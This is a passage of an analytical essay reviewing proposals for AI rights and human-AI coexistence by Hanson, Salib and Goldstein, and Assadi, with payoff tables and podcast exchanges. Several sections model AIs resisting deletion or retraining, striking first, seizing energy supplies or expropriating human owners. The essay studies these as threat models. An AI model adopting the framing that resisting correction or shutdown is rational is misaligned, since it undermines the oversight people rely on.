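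In ordinary generational change, most parents keep some authority until they are old, then die of causes unrelated to their descendants. Hanson sees that fast change could break this pattern even if all our descendants were human, because they might live alongside us, disagree with us and have more power. We can hope they would let older minds retire to the margins and live off their investments, but he calls such hopes "far from assured" if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years would now. This is a reason to worry more about human descendants, but it doesn't show that AIs are any safer.

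In the comments on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, a post linking to a conversation with him, a reader mocks the idea that because future humans may not preserve our values, we should be fairly content for AIs to murder us within the decade. Hanson himself treats mass killing as a disaster to prevent, but the objection shows that his argument leaves out the difference between having descendants with different values and being killed. A person can accept that her great-grandchildren will reject her religion and still refuse to be killed for the sake of their beliefs.

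### Whether past drift was acceptable

The fourth step assumes that people accept how values have changed. We may be glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix our values forever, but Carlsmith argues that this proves little, because almost any successors would be glad to have their own values. Even beings devoted to causing suffering would be glad that no one had stopped them from existing. A better test is whether the Greeks would approve of the changes after reflection. If someone could persuade Aristotle that slavery is wrong, then abolishing it was an improvement by his own standards.

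Hanson cannot easily use this defence, because he denies that reasoning played much part in changing values. He also writes that most people in the past would probably have voted against most of the changes if they had understood what was coming. They accepted the drift largely because they did not foresee it. If they would have been horrified even on reflection, we have reason to expect that we would be too. Carlsmith infers that anyone who cares about the future then has a reason to exert more control over it, including over future humans. He is uneasy about that conclusion and credits Hanson with noticing the problem.

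Hanson's recent work on what he calls cultural drift makes it even harder to treat past change as acceptable. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes an essay in which he calls his own culture broken and says he feels betrayed by it. He has also written on Overcoming Bias about trying to save cherished parts of our culture from being discarded by successor civilisations. A critic of AI succession could express much the same concerns.

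However, he complains more that cultures have stopped adapting than that values have changed. On Faggella's podcast he warned that the present world order will probably collapse and be replaced by a more adaptive one. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he hopes that people will let capitalism shape AI cultures more freely than they let it shape human life, and that the resulting competition will end the drift. A commenter asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. Hanson cannot answer this by appealing to adaptiveness alone, since a civilisation could be highly adaptive and have no people in it.

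In the same post, Hanson warns against laws that tie AIs to human culture, but also against granting them so many rights and protections that competition cannot shape them. He wants AIs to be free to trade but not sheltered from the market as humans are, so his support for AI rights stops short of legal equality with humans.

### What Hanson would accept

A reader of Overcoming Bias told Hanson that he did not seem to deny that AI would eventually end biological humanity, and that he did not mind because he saw AIs as descendants. The reader called this a disagreement about values, not predictions. But Hanson and his opponents also disagree about predictions, since he expects mostly gradual and lawful change and they expect AIs to kill everyone.

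Hanson would probably deny wanting replacement. He writes warmly of AIs creating "even more spectacular kinds of minds", but in these essays he does not ask humans to make way. On the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, he agreed with his co-host that it would be horrifying to belong to the last generation. But if AIs are descendants, he might not consider a generation that left AIs but no human children to be the last.

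Hanson would accept, as a forecast, that humans may well lose their central place. His proposal could contribute to this because free AIs can keep what they earn, although agency rents might shift some power even to AIs that humans still own. He would not much mind if AIs rose by fair rules, but he would object to theft and slaughter. He would be least likely to accept that losing control already amounts to replacement, because he thinks every generation hands control to its descendants.

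Hanson's 2009 argument does not depend on any of this. He treats robots as foreigners there, and people can want law-abiding neighbours without regarding them as family. Someone who dreads succession could support shared law as the best protection available. She would have to accept a comfortable life without control, but she would not have to welcome it.

She would have more trouble with Hanson's claims about drift, because law is part of culture. He lists it among the things AIs will inherit from us, and he thinks that what descendants inherit changes. If a decade brings a thousand years' worth of change, a property title from the start of that decade may soon be worth only as much as a claim from the year 1000 is today, and hardly anyone now supports themselves with a claim that old. Hanson can take some comfort because he would still consider whoever cancelled the title a descendant.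 Anyone who doesn't see it that way has reason to ask for more than shared law, such as AIs that care about humans or limits on how fast the law can change.

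## Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein: AI rights for the sake of human safety

Hanson expects powerful AIs to keep to a law they share with humans because they would also need it among themselves. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, focus instead on what AIs and humans could gain from dealing with each other. In an article for the Virginia Law Review, they use game theory to argue that humans would be safer if AIs could make contracts, own property and sue. Their argument applies whether or not AIs can suffer or deserve rights. But it requires that AIs gain more from trading with humans than from attacking them, which is harder to count on once AIs do nearly all work better than people can.

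### Which AIs would get rights

Salib and Goldstein consider moderately powerful AIs that can anticipate what others will do and whose goals partly conflict with human goals. An AI can fit this description without being conscious, as long as its behaviour reliably pursues some goal. Salib told Daniel Filan in episode 44 of the podcast AXRP, released in June 2025, that he was not assuming AIs whose goals are the exact reverse of ours. Trade could not pacify an AI that valued human suffering for its own sake, because anything it gained would be a loss for humans.

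"Moderately powerful" covers a wide range. Humans can reliably control AIs below that range, such as GPT-4, which its owner could switch off at any time. AIs above it could defeat humanity with almost no loss or risk, and Salib and Goldstein think giving them rights would make no difference: "We are dead either way." A moderately powerful AI might win a war against humans, but it might also lose, or destroy much of what it was fighting for.

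It may be impossible to tell when AIs are about to enter this range, so Salib and Goldstein would rather grant rights too early than too late. They suggest that the best time might be as soon as an AI can reliably use the rights to its own advantage. Similarly, most American states let minors cancel their contracts because children who could bind themselves would often make foolish bargains.

### Why both sides attack

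Under current law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it. It often has good reason to do so, because an AI that shares 40 per cent of the company's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 per cent. The AI has reason to resist, because it cannot achieve its goals if it is deleted or retrained to have different ones. If it resists, courts and police will side with the company, so the AI has to protect itself from everyone, not only the company. The company gets most of the benefit of shutting the AI down, while the rest of humanity shares the risk of retaliation.

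Salib and Goldstein call this situation the state of nature, because the AIs in it have no legal protection. They model it as a game between two players, humans and AIs, each of whom can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack might mean shutting the AIs down, retraining them or taking total control of them. Both sides have reason to make an attack decisive, since a half-beaten enemy could strike back. The AIs' payoff comes first in each cell:

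| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by keeping the peace. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is the better choice whatever the AIs expect humans to do, and humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

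The exact figures are arbitrary, but their order reflects some assumptions about war. A successful attacker gains the resources the other side would have used, fighting destroys some of those resources, war is most destructive when both sides attack, and attacking is better than being attacked. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that relations between humans and AIs could instead resemble another game, such as an assurance game, in which each side prefers peace as long as it trusts the other to keep it. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. That makes it a good test of a remedy, but it cannot show that war is likely, because the incentive to attack is one of its assumptions.

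Threatening AIs with punishment would not change the result, because an AI that already expects humans to delete it has nothing more to lose by breaking the law.

### Why protection from harm is not enough

One could instead forbid people to delete AIs or change their goals without consent. Owners could still make the AIs work for them all day. Salib and Goldstein model this by letting humans either exploit AIs or ignore them, while AIs either attack or obey:

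| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs obey | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans exploit the AIs, the AIs get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so they obey. If the AIs obey, humans get 3,500 by exploiting them and 3,000 by leaving them alone, so they exploit them. Neither side can do better by changing its choice alone, which makes this pair of choices a Nash equilibrium, and both sides do better than in a war. But if humans left the AIs alone, the AIs could get 5,000 by attacking, so humans would be safe only as long as they kept exploiting the AIs.

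This peace also depends on the particular payoffs. The AIs' 1,500 comes out of the 5,000 that humans would get by attacking AIs that do not fight back. Salib and Goldstein try lowering this payoff to 3,999, as if attacking were somewhat less rewarding. The state of nature is still a prisoner's dilemma, but protection from harm can no longer solve it. The AIs need more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting them, which together exceed 3,999.

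Even where the figures allow peace, the AIs might not trust it. Humans give something up by protecting AIs, so they always have a reason to withdraw the protection. That reason is stronger if they expect AIs to overtake them, because a side that expects to lose its lead does best to fight early. Salib and Goldstein mention the First World War and the Peloponnesian War as possible examples. An AI that foresaw this would attack first, which would return the game to its starting point.

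### How trade changes the game

Strangers who want to trade also face a prisoner's dilemma. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5 and the seller gets 0. The payoffs are reversed if the seller takes the money and delivers nothing. Neither will risk going first, so they don't trade and each gets 1. A contract lets the victim sue for damages, so cheating brings only 2, while an honest exchange brings each side 3.

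Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because if one side broke it, there would be no court left to enforce it and perhaps nobody left to bring a suit. But they could sign contracts for ordinary goods and services, which a court could enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, which it could use for its own goals. The rights to own property and to sue would protect what the AI earns.

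Each trade yields far less than a successful attack would, but both sides can trade again afterwards, whereas an attack ends the game. At 3 a round, each side has earned more than 5,000 after 1,667 rounds, which is more than it could have taken by force. Because humans also gain from the AIs' rights, they have less reason to withdraw them than if those rights only protected AIs from harm.

Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, though. If each side expects the other to attack, each side's best response is to attack, so peace requires trust as well as profit. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by showing AIs what humans intend. Granting rights to AIs that humans could still dominate would be especially convincing, because humans would be giving up some of the value they could extract by force.

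There is some evidence that trade has this effect among humans. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but both cases involved only humans, and neither side was about to become far more capable than the other.

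One of Salib and Goldstein's footnotes describes how the Portuguese Inquisition pursued rich merchants of Jewish descent, confiscated their assets and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business with Portugal, and trade suffered. Salib and Goldstein use the case to show why traders need protection from harm, but it also shows that a country may give up the gains from trade when a group within it profits from doing so. A model that treats humanity as one player leaves out this possibility, as well as the possibility that a few AIs might profit from a war that was bad for the rest.

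### How much trade peace requires

The figure of 1,667 rounds ignores discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and say that including discounting would generally just mean more rounds, but that is true only if the discounting is very slight.

A discount factor of 0.99 means that a payment next round is worth 99 per cent of the same payment now. A payment of *g* every round for ever is worth *g* + 0.99*g* + 0.99²*g* and so on, which adds up to *g* / (1 − 0.99), or 100*g*. At 3 a round, trade is worth no more than 300, however long it continues. It would be worth more than 5,000 only if the discount factor were above 0.9994.

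This illustration is not in the article, but it uses the payoffs from the state of nature. Suppose AIs at peace get the 3,000 they would get if both sides ignored each other, plus whatever they earn from trade. A successful attack would give them 5,000, so peace is better for them only if trade is worth more than 2,000 in total. At a discount factor of 0.99, that means more than 20 a round. Peace is worth 6,000 if trade brings 30 a round, but only 4,000 if it brings 10, in which case the AIs do better to attack.

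These numbers are only illustrative. A war the AIs might lose would be worth less to them than 5,000, and patient AIs would discount the future less. But the example shows that a long future of trade does not guarantee peace if each round is worth too little. Salib told Filan that the model was meant to guide intuition, and that simplifications such as two players and no discount rate would be false in the real world. He would like game theorists to work out when the argument holds.

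### What humans would have left to sell

At first, humans could sell resources to AIs. Humans own the computers, so an AI that wanted more computing power could buy it and avoid a war that might destroy them. But Salib and Goldstein accept that this would work only until humans had sold the resources. After that, peace would depend on human labour being worth something to AIs.

Humans might stay better than AIs at some tasks for longer than people expect, perhaps because human hands are good at delicate work or because little training data exists for some jobs. AIs that learned from human writing might even prefer that humans do certain tasks. Salib and Goldstein doubt that such advantages will last forever, so they rely mainly on comparative advantage, which humans can have even if they are worse than AIs at everything.

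Their example is Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice hires Betty because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. In the same way, an AI whose main goal was to find prime numbers might pay humans to look after its servers, even though it could do that work better itself. It would rather spend its computing power on finding primes, of which there are infinitely many. As it became better at finding them, it would lose more by doing anything else.

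Alice hires Betty because her own time is limited. An AI can copy itself, so whether it hires humans depends on what else is in short supply. If it is short of advanced chips, humans are useful because they can work without them. If it is short of energy, humans are in danger, because they need energy to live and would use more of it than the AI to do the same job. Salib and Goldstein say such an AI would have a strong incentive to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope a very capable AI would solve the energy shortage, perhaps by building fusion reactors, and then run short of chips instead. It might, but it could also build chip factories faster than power stations and remain short of energy.

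Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage either. When Filan pointed out that wages could fall below what people need to survive, Salib agreed and added that if far too many people could do the available work, their pay would fall almost to zero and "everybody dies". He also accepted that explaining a task to a human might cost an AI more than the human's work was worth. In their article, Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful about how well people could do. If AIs valued working servers highly enough, they might pay people well to maintain them, and the AIs' scientific discoveries would enrich an economy in which people still hired one another.

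An AI has reason to keep the peace because it gains from trade, and it gains more when human wages are lower. So AIs could still have strong reason to trade peacefully with humanity while many people earned too little to live on.

Trade would also have to seem as though it might continue indefinitely. If both sides knew when it would end, they would expect a war at that point. Each would then want to strike before the other, and the same reasoning would move the attack earlier and earlier until it made sense to attack now. Salib told Filan that it matters a lot that the end of comparative advantage not be obvious. Filan joked that we had better not look into it, then. Salib replied that, on balance, knowing more about the future would probably help people to shape it. There is still a real weakness here, because better economic forecasts might bring a war closer, and a very capable AI might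 make them whether or not humans wanted it to.

Even if human labour stays valuable, an AI that attacked humans might not lose all of that value. Salib and Goldstein count the death of human workers among an AI's losses from war. But an attack in their sense need only stop humans from pursuing their own goals, and conquerors have often kept a defeated people alive and working. AIs that could do the same would lose only the difference in value between willing and forced work. That difference may be large in skilled work, but it is smaller than the whole value of human labour, so trade would have to be worth more to prevent this kind of attack.

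Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights relies on human labour, unlike Guive Assadi's case for AI property rights. They say that private-law rights will do little good if human comparative advantage runs out.

### When rights could make things worse

An AI with property could buy computing power, weapons or influence. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could therefore make a disaster worse. A moderately powerful AI might trade peacefully for years and use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer needed humans or feared them. Humans might have won a war against it at the start but would have no chance by then.

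Salib and Goldstein propose duties to go with the rights. The law could forbid AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight, getting better at tasks that humans still do best, or investing in weapons or political influence. AIs might also have to tell regulators how they use their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI escape control, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. An AI with property would have something to lose, so fines could deter it where threats of deletion could not.

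Humans could also become more dangerous to attack. An off switch that worked only some of the time would still make war riskier for an AI. So would a system that could destroy the world's production of advanced chips in an emergency, and people could live without those chips more easily than AIs could. In the long run, Salib and Goldstein hope for something like the relationship between superpowers, in which both sides are too strong for war to be worthwhile.

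Salib and Goldstein conclude that AI rights, where they make any difference, are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. This follows fairly easily in their model, because humans and AIs are almost certain to fight without rights, so rights can at worst delay the war and make it deadlier. If the state of nature were really an assurance game, peace might be possible without rights, and giving AIs the means to grow stronger would be a greater risk.

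The duties may also be hard to enforce. A fine would do little to deter an AI that expected to escape control soon. An AI could also gain influence without buying it, because people's jobs and investments depended on the AI. Salib and Goldstein set no limit on how much of the world AIs may own.

Companies might respond to such a law by not building these AIs. Salib agreed with Filan that it would be hard to make money from an AI that could leave and work for itself. He thought companies might then turn to AIs without goals of their own, or move to a country without the law. To keep such AIs profitable to build, each could owe its makers 15 or 20 per cent of its revenue until investors had earned a hundred times what they put in. If the law discouraged companies from building such AIs, it would delay the replacement that critics expect it to cause.

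### Survival without control

Salib and Goldstein do not want AIs to replace humans. In an earlier abstract of the article, they say that human safety, not AI welfare, is the right framework for developing AI rights. They also seem to mind if replacement happens anyway, because they set conditions on AI rights that someone indifferent to replacement would have no reason to include. They would make the rights depend on good behaviour, and they expect humans to override them if an AI tried to seize power. They argue that this would matter less morally than overriding human rights, because AIs would have received their rights for the sake of human safety.

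However, if the conditions let humans cancel every AI's rights because of what one AI had done, a peaceful AI could lose everything through no fault of its own. It would then have less to lose by attacking. A rule that punished only the AIs responsible would reassure the others, but humans might not be able to tell which ones they were.

Whether the plan would lead to replacement depends largely on the balance of power. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both would prefer any settlement that gave them more. If the AIs instead had a 90 per cent chance of winning, they could expect 72 per cent and humans 8 per cent. The AIs would then accept peace only if it was worth at least 72 per cent to them, though future trade could supply part of that.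 Peace would still be better than war for humans, but they would get less from it as AIs became stronger.

Humans might still keep control of government. Salib and Goldstein call political rights for AIs "probably superfluous". They also describe a case for such rights, which is that AIs without a vote could not stop a future government from taxing away their property. But if politics mainly moves money from one group to another, giving AIs a vote would take something from humans and do little for peace. Barnett would eventually go further than Salib and Goldstein. If AIs owned most of the economy, though, denying them the vote might protect only humans' formal authority.

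Control is also harder to trade than vaccines or computing time. Salib told Filan that wars can happen when rivals want something they cannot divide, and suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union may have been such rivals if only one of them could dominate the world. If humans and AIs each wanted the final say over the future, trading other goods would not settle who got it.

Salib gave Guatemala as a more hopeful example. The United States could easily seize Guatemala's natural resources, but it buys coffee instead, because war is expensive and the trade is worth keeping. The example is good evidence that a strong country may respect a weak one's property for the sake of trade. But in 1954 the United States helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government, and the coffee trade continued. Humans who traded with much stronger AIs might likewise keep their lives and property but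 lose the power to govern themselves.

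## Guive Assadi: humans as owners who no longer work

Guive Assadi thinks humans could keep what they own even when nobody wants to hire them, whereas Salib and Goldstein rely on AIs wanting to buy human labour. In *The case for AI property rights* (last edited January 2026), he argues that AIs that own property would want property in general to be safe, and that robbing humans would make it less safe. Humans could then live on income from their property, without working.

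Assadi has a master's degree in history and, according to Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, worked as a research scholar at the Center for the Governance of AI. He is now chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells AI laboratories the simulated tasks on which they train their models. He therefore has a professional interest in AIs that can do human jobs, and readers may want to scrutinize his optimism accordingly. Kulveit says at least one Mechanize founder is a successionist, but that is not evidence of Assadi's own views on succession.

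In February 2026, Assadi told Filan on AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* that he would give property rights to AIs with fairly consistent goals across different situations, but not to the AIs of that time. The AIs that qualified could refuse work, earn wages, make contracts and own anything a person can own, such as land or shares. Humans could no longer own these AIs, but they could own the companies that make them, the suppliers of chips and data, and any other business.

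### Why the other states do not rob Alaska

Assadi estimates that Alaska is worth about a trillion dollars, excluding federal property. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Dividing Alaska's wealth among the other Americans would give each of them roughly $3,000. Assadi accepts that Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they don't do this mainly because people in every other state would wonder whether they were next. Anyone who expects to lose what they make has little reason to work or invest, so even the people who kept their property would find less to buy with it.

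His main historical example is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks seized Russian industry and requisitioned food between 1918 and 1921. On the figures he gave Filan, industrial output fell 80 per cent and the grain harvest fell 40 per cent. A civil war was going on at the same time, so the seizures cannot explain the whole collapse. A difference that matters more for AI is that the Bolsheviks took farms and factories from people who were running them, whereas the humans in Assadi's future would not be running anything.

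Assadi calls secure property a focal point in a coordination game, meaning a rule that each party follows because it expects the others to follow it, much as drivers keep to one side of the road. The rule does not depend on affection, shared values or a balance of military power. He does not think it comes from human instinct either, since hunter-gatherers expect a successful hunter to share his kill, and they ridicule, ostracise and occasionally murder one who refuses. If humans learned to respect property because it was useful, AIs with very different minds might do the same. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips, and it would have to weigh that against the risks of a revolution.

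### Drawing the line at those who produce nothing

Filan doubted that the rule would cover humans. Property rights are useful because they encourage productive people to work and invest, so AIs would lose little by withdrawing those rights from people who do neither. An American can easily imagine being in an Alaskan's position, but an AI that does valuable work might see no resemblance between itself and a human who does none. AIs could then agree that only those who produce something keep their property.

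Assadi replied on AXRP that the AIs would be agreeing to a rule under which they would later lose their own property. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, A, B and C, with A the least capable. The A AIs still have jobs, but one day better AIs will do those jobs, and the A AIs will have savings but no work to sell. They will then be in the position humans are in now. If they have helped establish that those who are no longer useful lose their property, they will lose their savings too.

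A rough calculation, which is not Assadi's, shows how strong this fear would have to be. Suppose humans own a share *h* of all wealth, and the AIs would divide it among themselves in proportion to what each already has. Every AI's wealth would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*). Let *q* be the extra chance, created by the precedent, that an AI later loses everything. On average, each AI would end up with (1 − *q*)/(1 − *h*) times its original wealth, so the AIs gain from robbery only if *q* is smaller than *h*. If humans own half of all wealth, it takes an extra risk of 50 per cent to deter the AIs, but if humans own 1 per cent, a 1 per cent risk is enough. Other things being equal, human rentiers would therefore be safer with a smaller share of wealth. Fighting and economic damage would make robbery less attractive, while a long wait before obsolescence would make it more attractive.

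The reply also depends on AI progress continuing after humans have become obsolete. Filan thought this plausible, though he could imagine a distant point at which nobody could improve AIs any further. Assadi answered that the economy might still change with fashion. For example, an AI that excelled at making the animal-shaped rubber bracelets children wore when he was twelve might have no work once the fad passed. He said this was very speculative. He also suggested that AIs might want to retire and enjoy their wealth, but he and Filan agreed that a company building an AI to work would prefer that it not want this.

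AIs might avoid obsolescence if they or their owners could keep upgrading them. Assadi asked why humans could not have upgrades too. Filan thought AIs would be easier to upgrade because engineers can design them for it, whereas the brain did not evolve to be upgraded. If humans could be upgraded too, though, they would have jobs again, and the argument about rentiers would be unnecessary.

Assadi thinks that even AIs sure they will never be obsolete would depend on others that were less sure. Filan imagined that such AIs did 60 per cent of the work and weaker AIs did the rest. If the strong AIs robbed humans, the weaker ones might strike or demand higher wages to cover the danger. Filan pointed out that the strong AIs could instead destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which no human conqueror could do. Assadi replied that AIs facing this could wreck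 their own computers first, and that an economy might always need small, cheap models for repetitive jobs, so the strong AIs would have to rebuild them. The safety of humans would depend on how well weaker AIs could defend themselves, which is an open question.

Filan's most awkward example was eating pigs. People who expect AIs to surpass them have a reason to show that the strong should spare the weak, yet most of them eat meat. Filan believed that vegetarianism was more common among people who work on AI risk than in the general population, but still a minority practice. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs would always know that better AIs were coming. He added that pigs do not observe any rule against killing, so there is nothing to reciprocate, but he also wondered whether he should go back to being a vegetarian. The example counts against him because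 people who work on AI risk have thought about being surpassed, and most of them still eat meat. It is not decisive, because robbing human shareholders would set a precedent in the courts that protect the AIs' own property, while eating a pig does not threaten the eater's property in this way.

### Many AIs, developing slowly

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AIs can switch to a different system of property and consider the switch worthwhile. One superintelligence might own everything, AIs with superhuman coordination might recognise only one another's property, or AIs in general might exclude humans simply for being human. His argument therefore requires AI to develop fairly slowly, with many different AIs, none dominant and none able to coordinate perfectly with the rest.

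In Assadi's scenario, each AI would have to worry about what the others would do next, whereas a single dominant AI would have no one to set an example for. In *On owning galaxies*, Simon Lermen dismisses the idea that people will one day exchange their AI shares for galaxies. One commenter asks readers to imagine being a superintelligence that could either keep the universe or hand it to the less intelligent species that made it. That choice is easy, but only because the question gives the decision to one AI.

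To estimate how likely a single dominant AI is, Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which AIs improve their own software. In the model, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever total research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. If *r* is 2, for example, doubling the research makes the software four times as efficient, so the same chips can do four times as much AI research. If *r* is 0.5, the software becomes only about 1.4 times as efficient. Assadi thinks *r* has recently been about as likely to exceed 1 as not, though he calls the estimates extremely noisy. But recent progress also drew on growing supplies of chips and data, which a very fast takeoff would leave no time to expand. He puts the chance of such a takeoff at 5 to 10 per cent.

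Otherwise he expects a long period in which AIs are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. AIs would work alongside humans, hold accounts and sign contracts under human law, and still be using that law when human labour lost its value. This argument would still hold if AIs mastered all his examples of tasks they do badly, such as booking flights and changing light bulbs, as long as they did not acquire every skill at once.

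Assadi applies bargaining theory to coordination among AIs. According to the theory, even perfectly rational parties may fail to agree, because they cannot reveal their strength without giving away an advantage or cannot commit to keeping a promise later. AIs could perhaps build a "treaty bot", a jointly designed AI that enforces an agreement, but one party might hide a back door in it. Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than people do, but still to rely on one another's past behaviour.

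Filan wondered whether AIs might coordinate in ways that humans could not understand, just as ants cannot understand wages. Assadi compared this to Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man may know nothing of Amazon's corporate structure, but he understands buying and selling, and Amazon does not take his stall. This comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because Amazon does not run the police and the man is also protected by a government that answers to people like him.

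Assadi thinks AIs would have little reason to divide the world into AIs and humans, unless humans gave them one by denying rights to all AIs. He cites slave revolts in Rome and Haiti that ended in the killing of free people. He treats the British settlement of Tasmania as the closest case he knows of to a complete and economically rational dispossession. There, the gap in technology was enormous and the two peoples had never shared a legal system. Giving AIs property rights early would bring them and humans under a shared legal system, but it would not slow AI development or keep one company's AI from pulling ahead.

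### Losing some of it

Seizing everything from a whole class of owners would frighten other owners, but a smaller seizure might not. Assadi's own account of the Cherokees shows that a smaller seizure could still take most of what a group owns. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which Assadi told Filan might have let them live on about a tenth of their land. Jefferson wanted them to give up the rest in what Assadi called a "semi-coerced sale". Andrew Jackson later broke the government's treaties and drove the Cherokees out. Assadi thinks Jackson's policy was irrational even on selfish grounds, because other tribes learned not to trust the United States. He considers Jefferson's plan economically rational, though he does not claim it was just.

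AIs could make humans a similar offer. If people can live comfortably on a tenth of what they own, AIs might press them to sell the rest cheaply and guarantee that they could keep that tenth. Weaker AIs would have some reason to object, but much less than if humans lost everything. When Filan asked about a war in which humans lost 10 per cent of their property, Assadi said such a war was much more likely if AIs had no rights. He expects future wars and revolutions in which some people lose their property, and distinguishes this from the extinction that worries most people who write about AI risk.

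Filan also worried about a chain reaction. Suppose no AI thought robbery worthwhile, but each had a 0.5 per cent chance of trying it anyway. If their decisions were independent, a group of 139 AIs would be more likely than not to include one that tried. If that AI succeeded, the others would have less reason to hold back. Assadi found this "somewhat concerning" and hoped that AIs would police one another. They would need to coordinate well enough to stop a thief, but not so well that they could all rob humans together.

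Assadi told Filan he guessed that the overall risk of something like human extinction or enslavement would be 5 to 10 per cent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not. Much of the remaining danger comes from an AI, or a tightly coordinated society of AIs, that quickly outgrows the rest of the world economy. He says property rights cannot solve that problem, and he thinks well of a separate proposal to impose punitive damages on companies that nearly cause an intelligence explosion.

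### Owners without a government

At first, property rights would supplement other protections. An AI that could keep its wages would repay the cost of its training only if it wanted to, so Assadi expects companies to work harder at making AIs that care about their makers. Filan objected that if companies could do this reliably, humans would hardly need property rights. Assadi agreed, but he expects AIs' values to drift as later generations replace the first. Property rights are meant to protect humans later, when the AIs running the economy may no longer care much about people.

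Humans and AIs would coexist under the same property law in such a world, but control could still pass to the AIs. Owning things brings some control, since a landowner chooses what to build and shareholders elect directors. But Assadi told Filan that if humans build AIs, the AIs will eventually control most property whatever rights the law gives them, because they will earn more and invest what they earn. Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *dos capital*, arguing that AIs allowed to own capital would come to control all of it, and asking why anyone should assume that humans would still make meaningful decisions.

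Self-government, unlike ownership, lets people make the rules under which everyone holds property, including those on tax, land and inheritance. Assadi neither asks for AIs to have the vote nor reserves it for humans. He told Filan that he expects a variety of political communities with different mixtures of humans and AIs, but said little about who would govern them.

Owners' fear of being expropriated next protects human property much better than it protects human voting rights. Investors need to know that they will keep their returns, and many have felt safe enough in countries where they could not choose the government. Assadi counts modern China among the places where property is secure enough for a complex economy to work. AIs could therefore abolish every human parliament and give other owners little cause for alarm, as long as they left shareholdings intact.

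In several of Assadi's historical examples, families stayed rich while foreigners governed their countries. To show that conquerors seldom take everything, he mentions the Aztec royal family, whose members became Spanish nobles, and Indian royal houses that kept their lands throughout British rule. These examples support his claim about property but, like Salib's example of Guatemala, offer no reassurance about self-government.

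For people who own nothing, the vote might matter more than property rights. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, discusses an argument that AI could freeze inequality among humans. Once AIs do all the work, including founding companies, nobody can move up by working, and if everyone has equally good AI advisers, every fortune grows at the same rate. A person born without assets would then depend on gifts or on a government willing to redistribute wealth. Secure property rights would protect the wealth of the rich from redistribution, and without a vote she would have little power to change that.

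Even great wealth might not give people a say in the future. A commenter on Lermen's post, who argues that money could keep its value, quotes a scenario in which billionaires become trillionaires but still rank below the few people who control the AIs. In Assadi's future, where nobody owns the AIs, the AIs themselves might rank above the trillionaires.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, written at the Center for the Governance of AI, Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He uses farming as a precedent. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they won the fights over territory and the older way of life mostly disappeared. In one of his hypothetical cases, digital minds become the world's main inhabitants and decision-makers, and competition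 gradually changes what they want.

Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or defences so good that a community could ignore its competitors. If each has a 70 per cent chance of being absent, given that the ones before it are absent, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 34 per cent, setting aside extinction and AI takeover. These figures are illustrative, and he does not defend any particular estimate. He leaves open whether such a future would be good or bad, but thinks it could count as an existential catastrophe if it fell far enough short of what was possible.

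The two works are in tension. The later one argues that human property is safest when no AI dominates and AIs cannot coordinate too well. But a dominant power and strong coordination are two of the three safeguards in the earlier paper. Without them, competition would decide the world's future unless defence turned out to be much easier than attack. Human shareholders would have to live with the result, even if AIs were too disunited to rob them.

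## Matthew Barnett: peaceful disempowerment as an acceptable outcome

Assadi leaves open whether a future run by AIs would be good. Matthew Barnett thinks it could be, even if humans had very little influence in it. In December 2024 he argued that humans would be safer if AIs had legal freedoms. In January 2025 he added a moral argument, that humans should be willing to lose their dominance to AIs as long as it happens peacefully. Kulveit questioned Barnett's motives and consistency later that year, but readers can assess the arguments without resolving that dispute.

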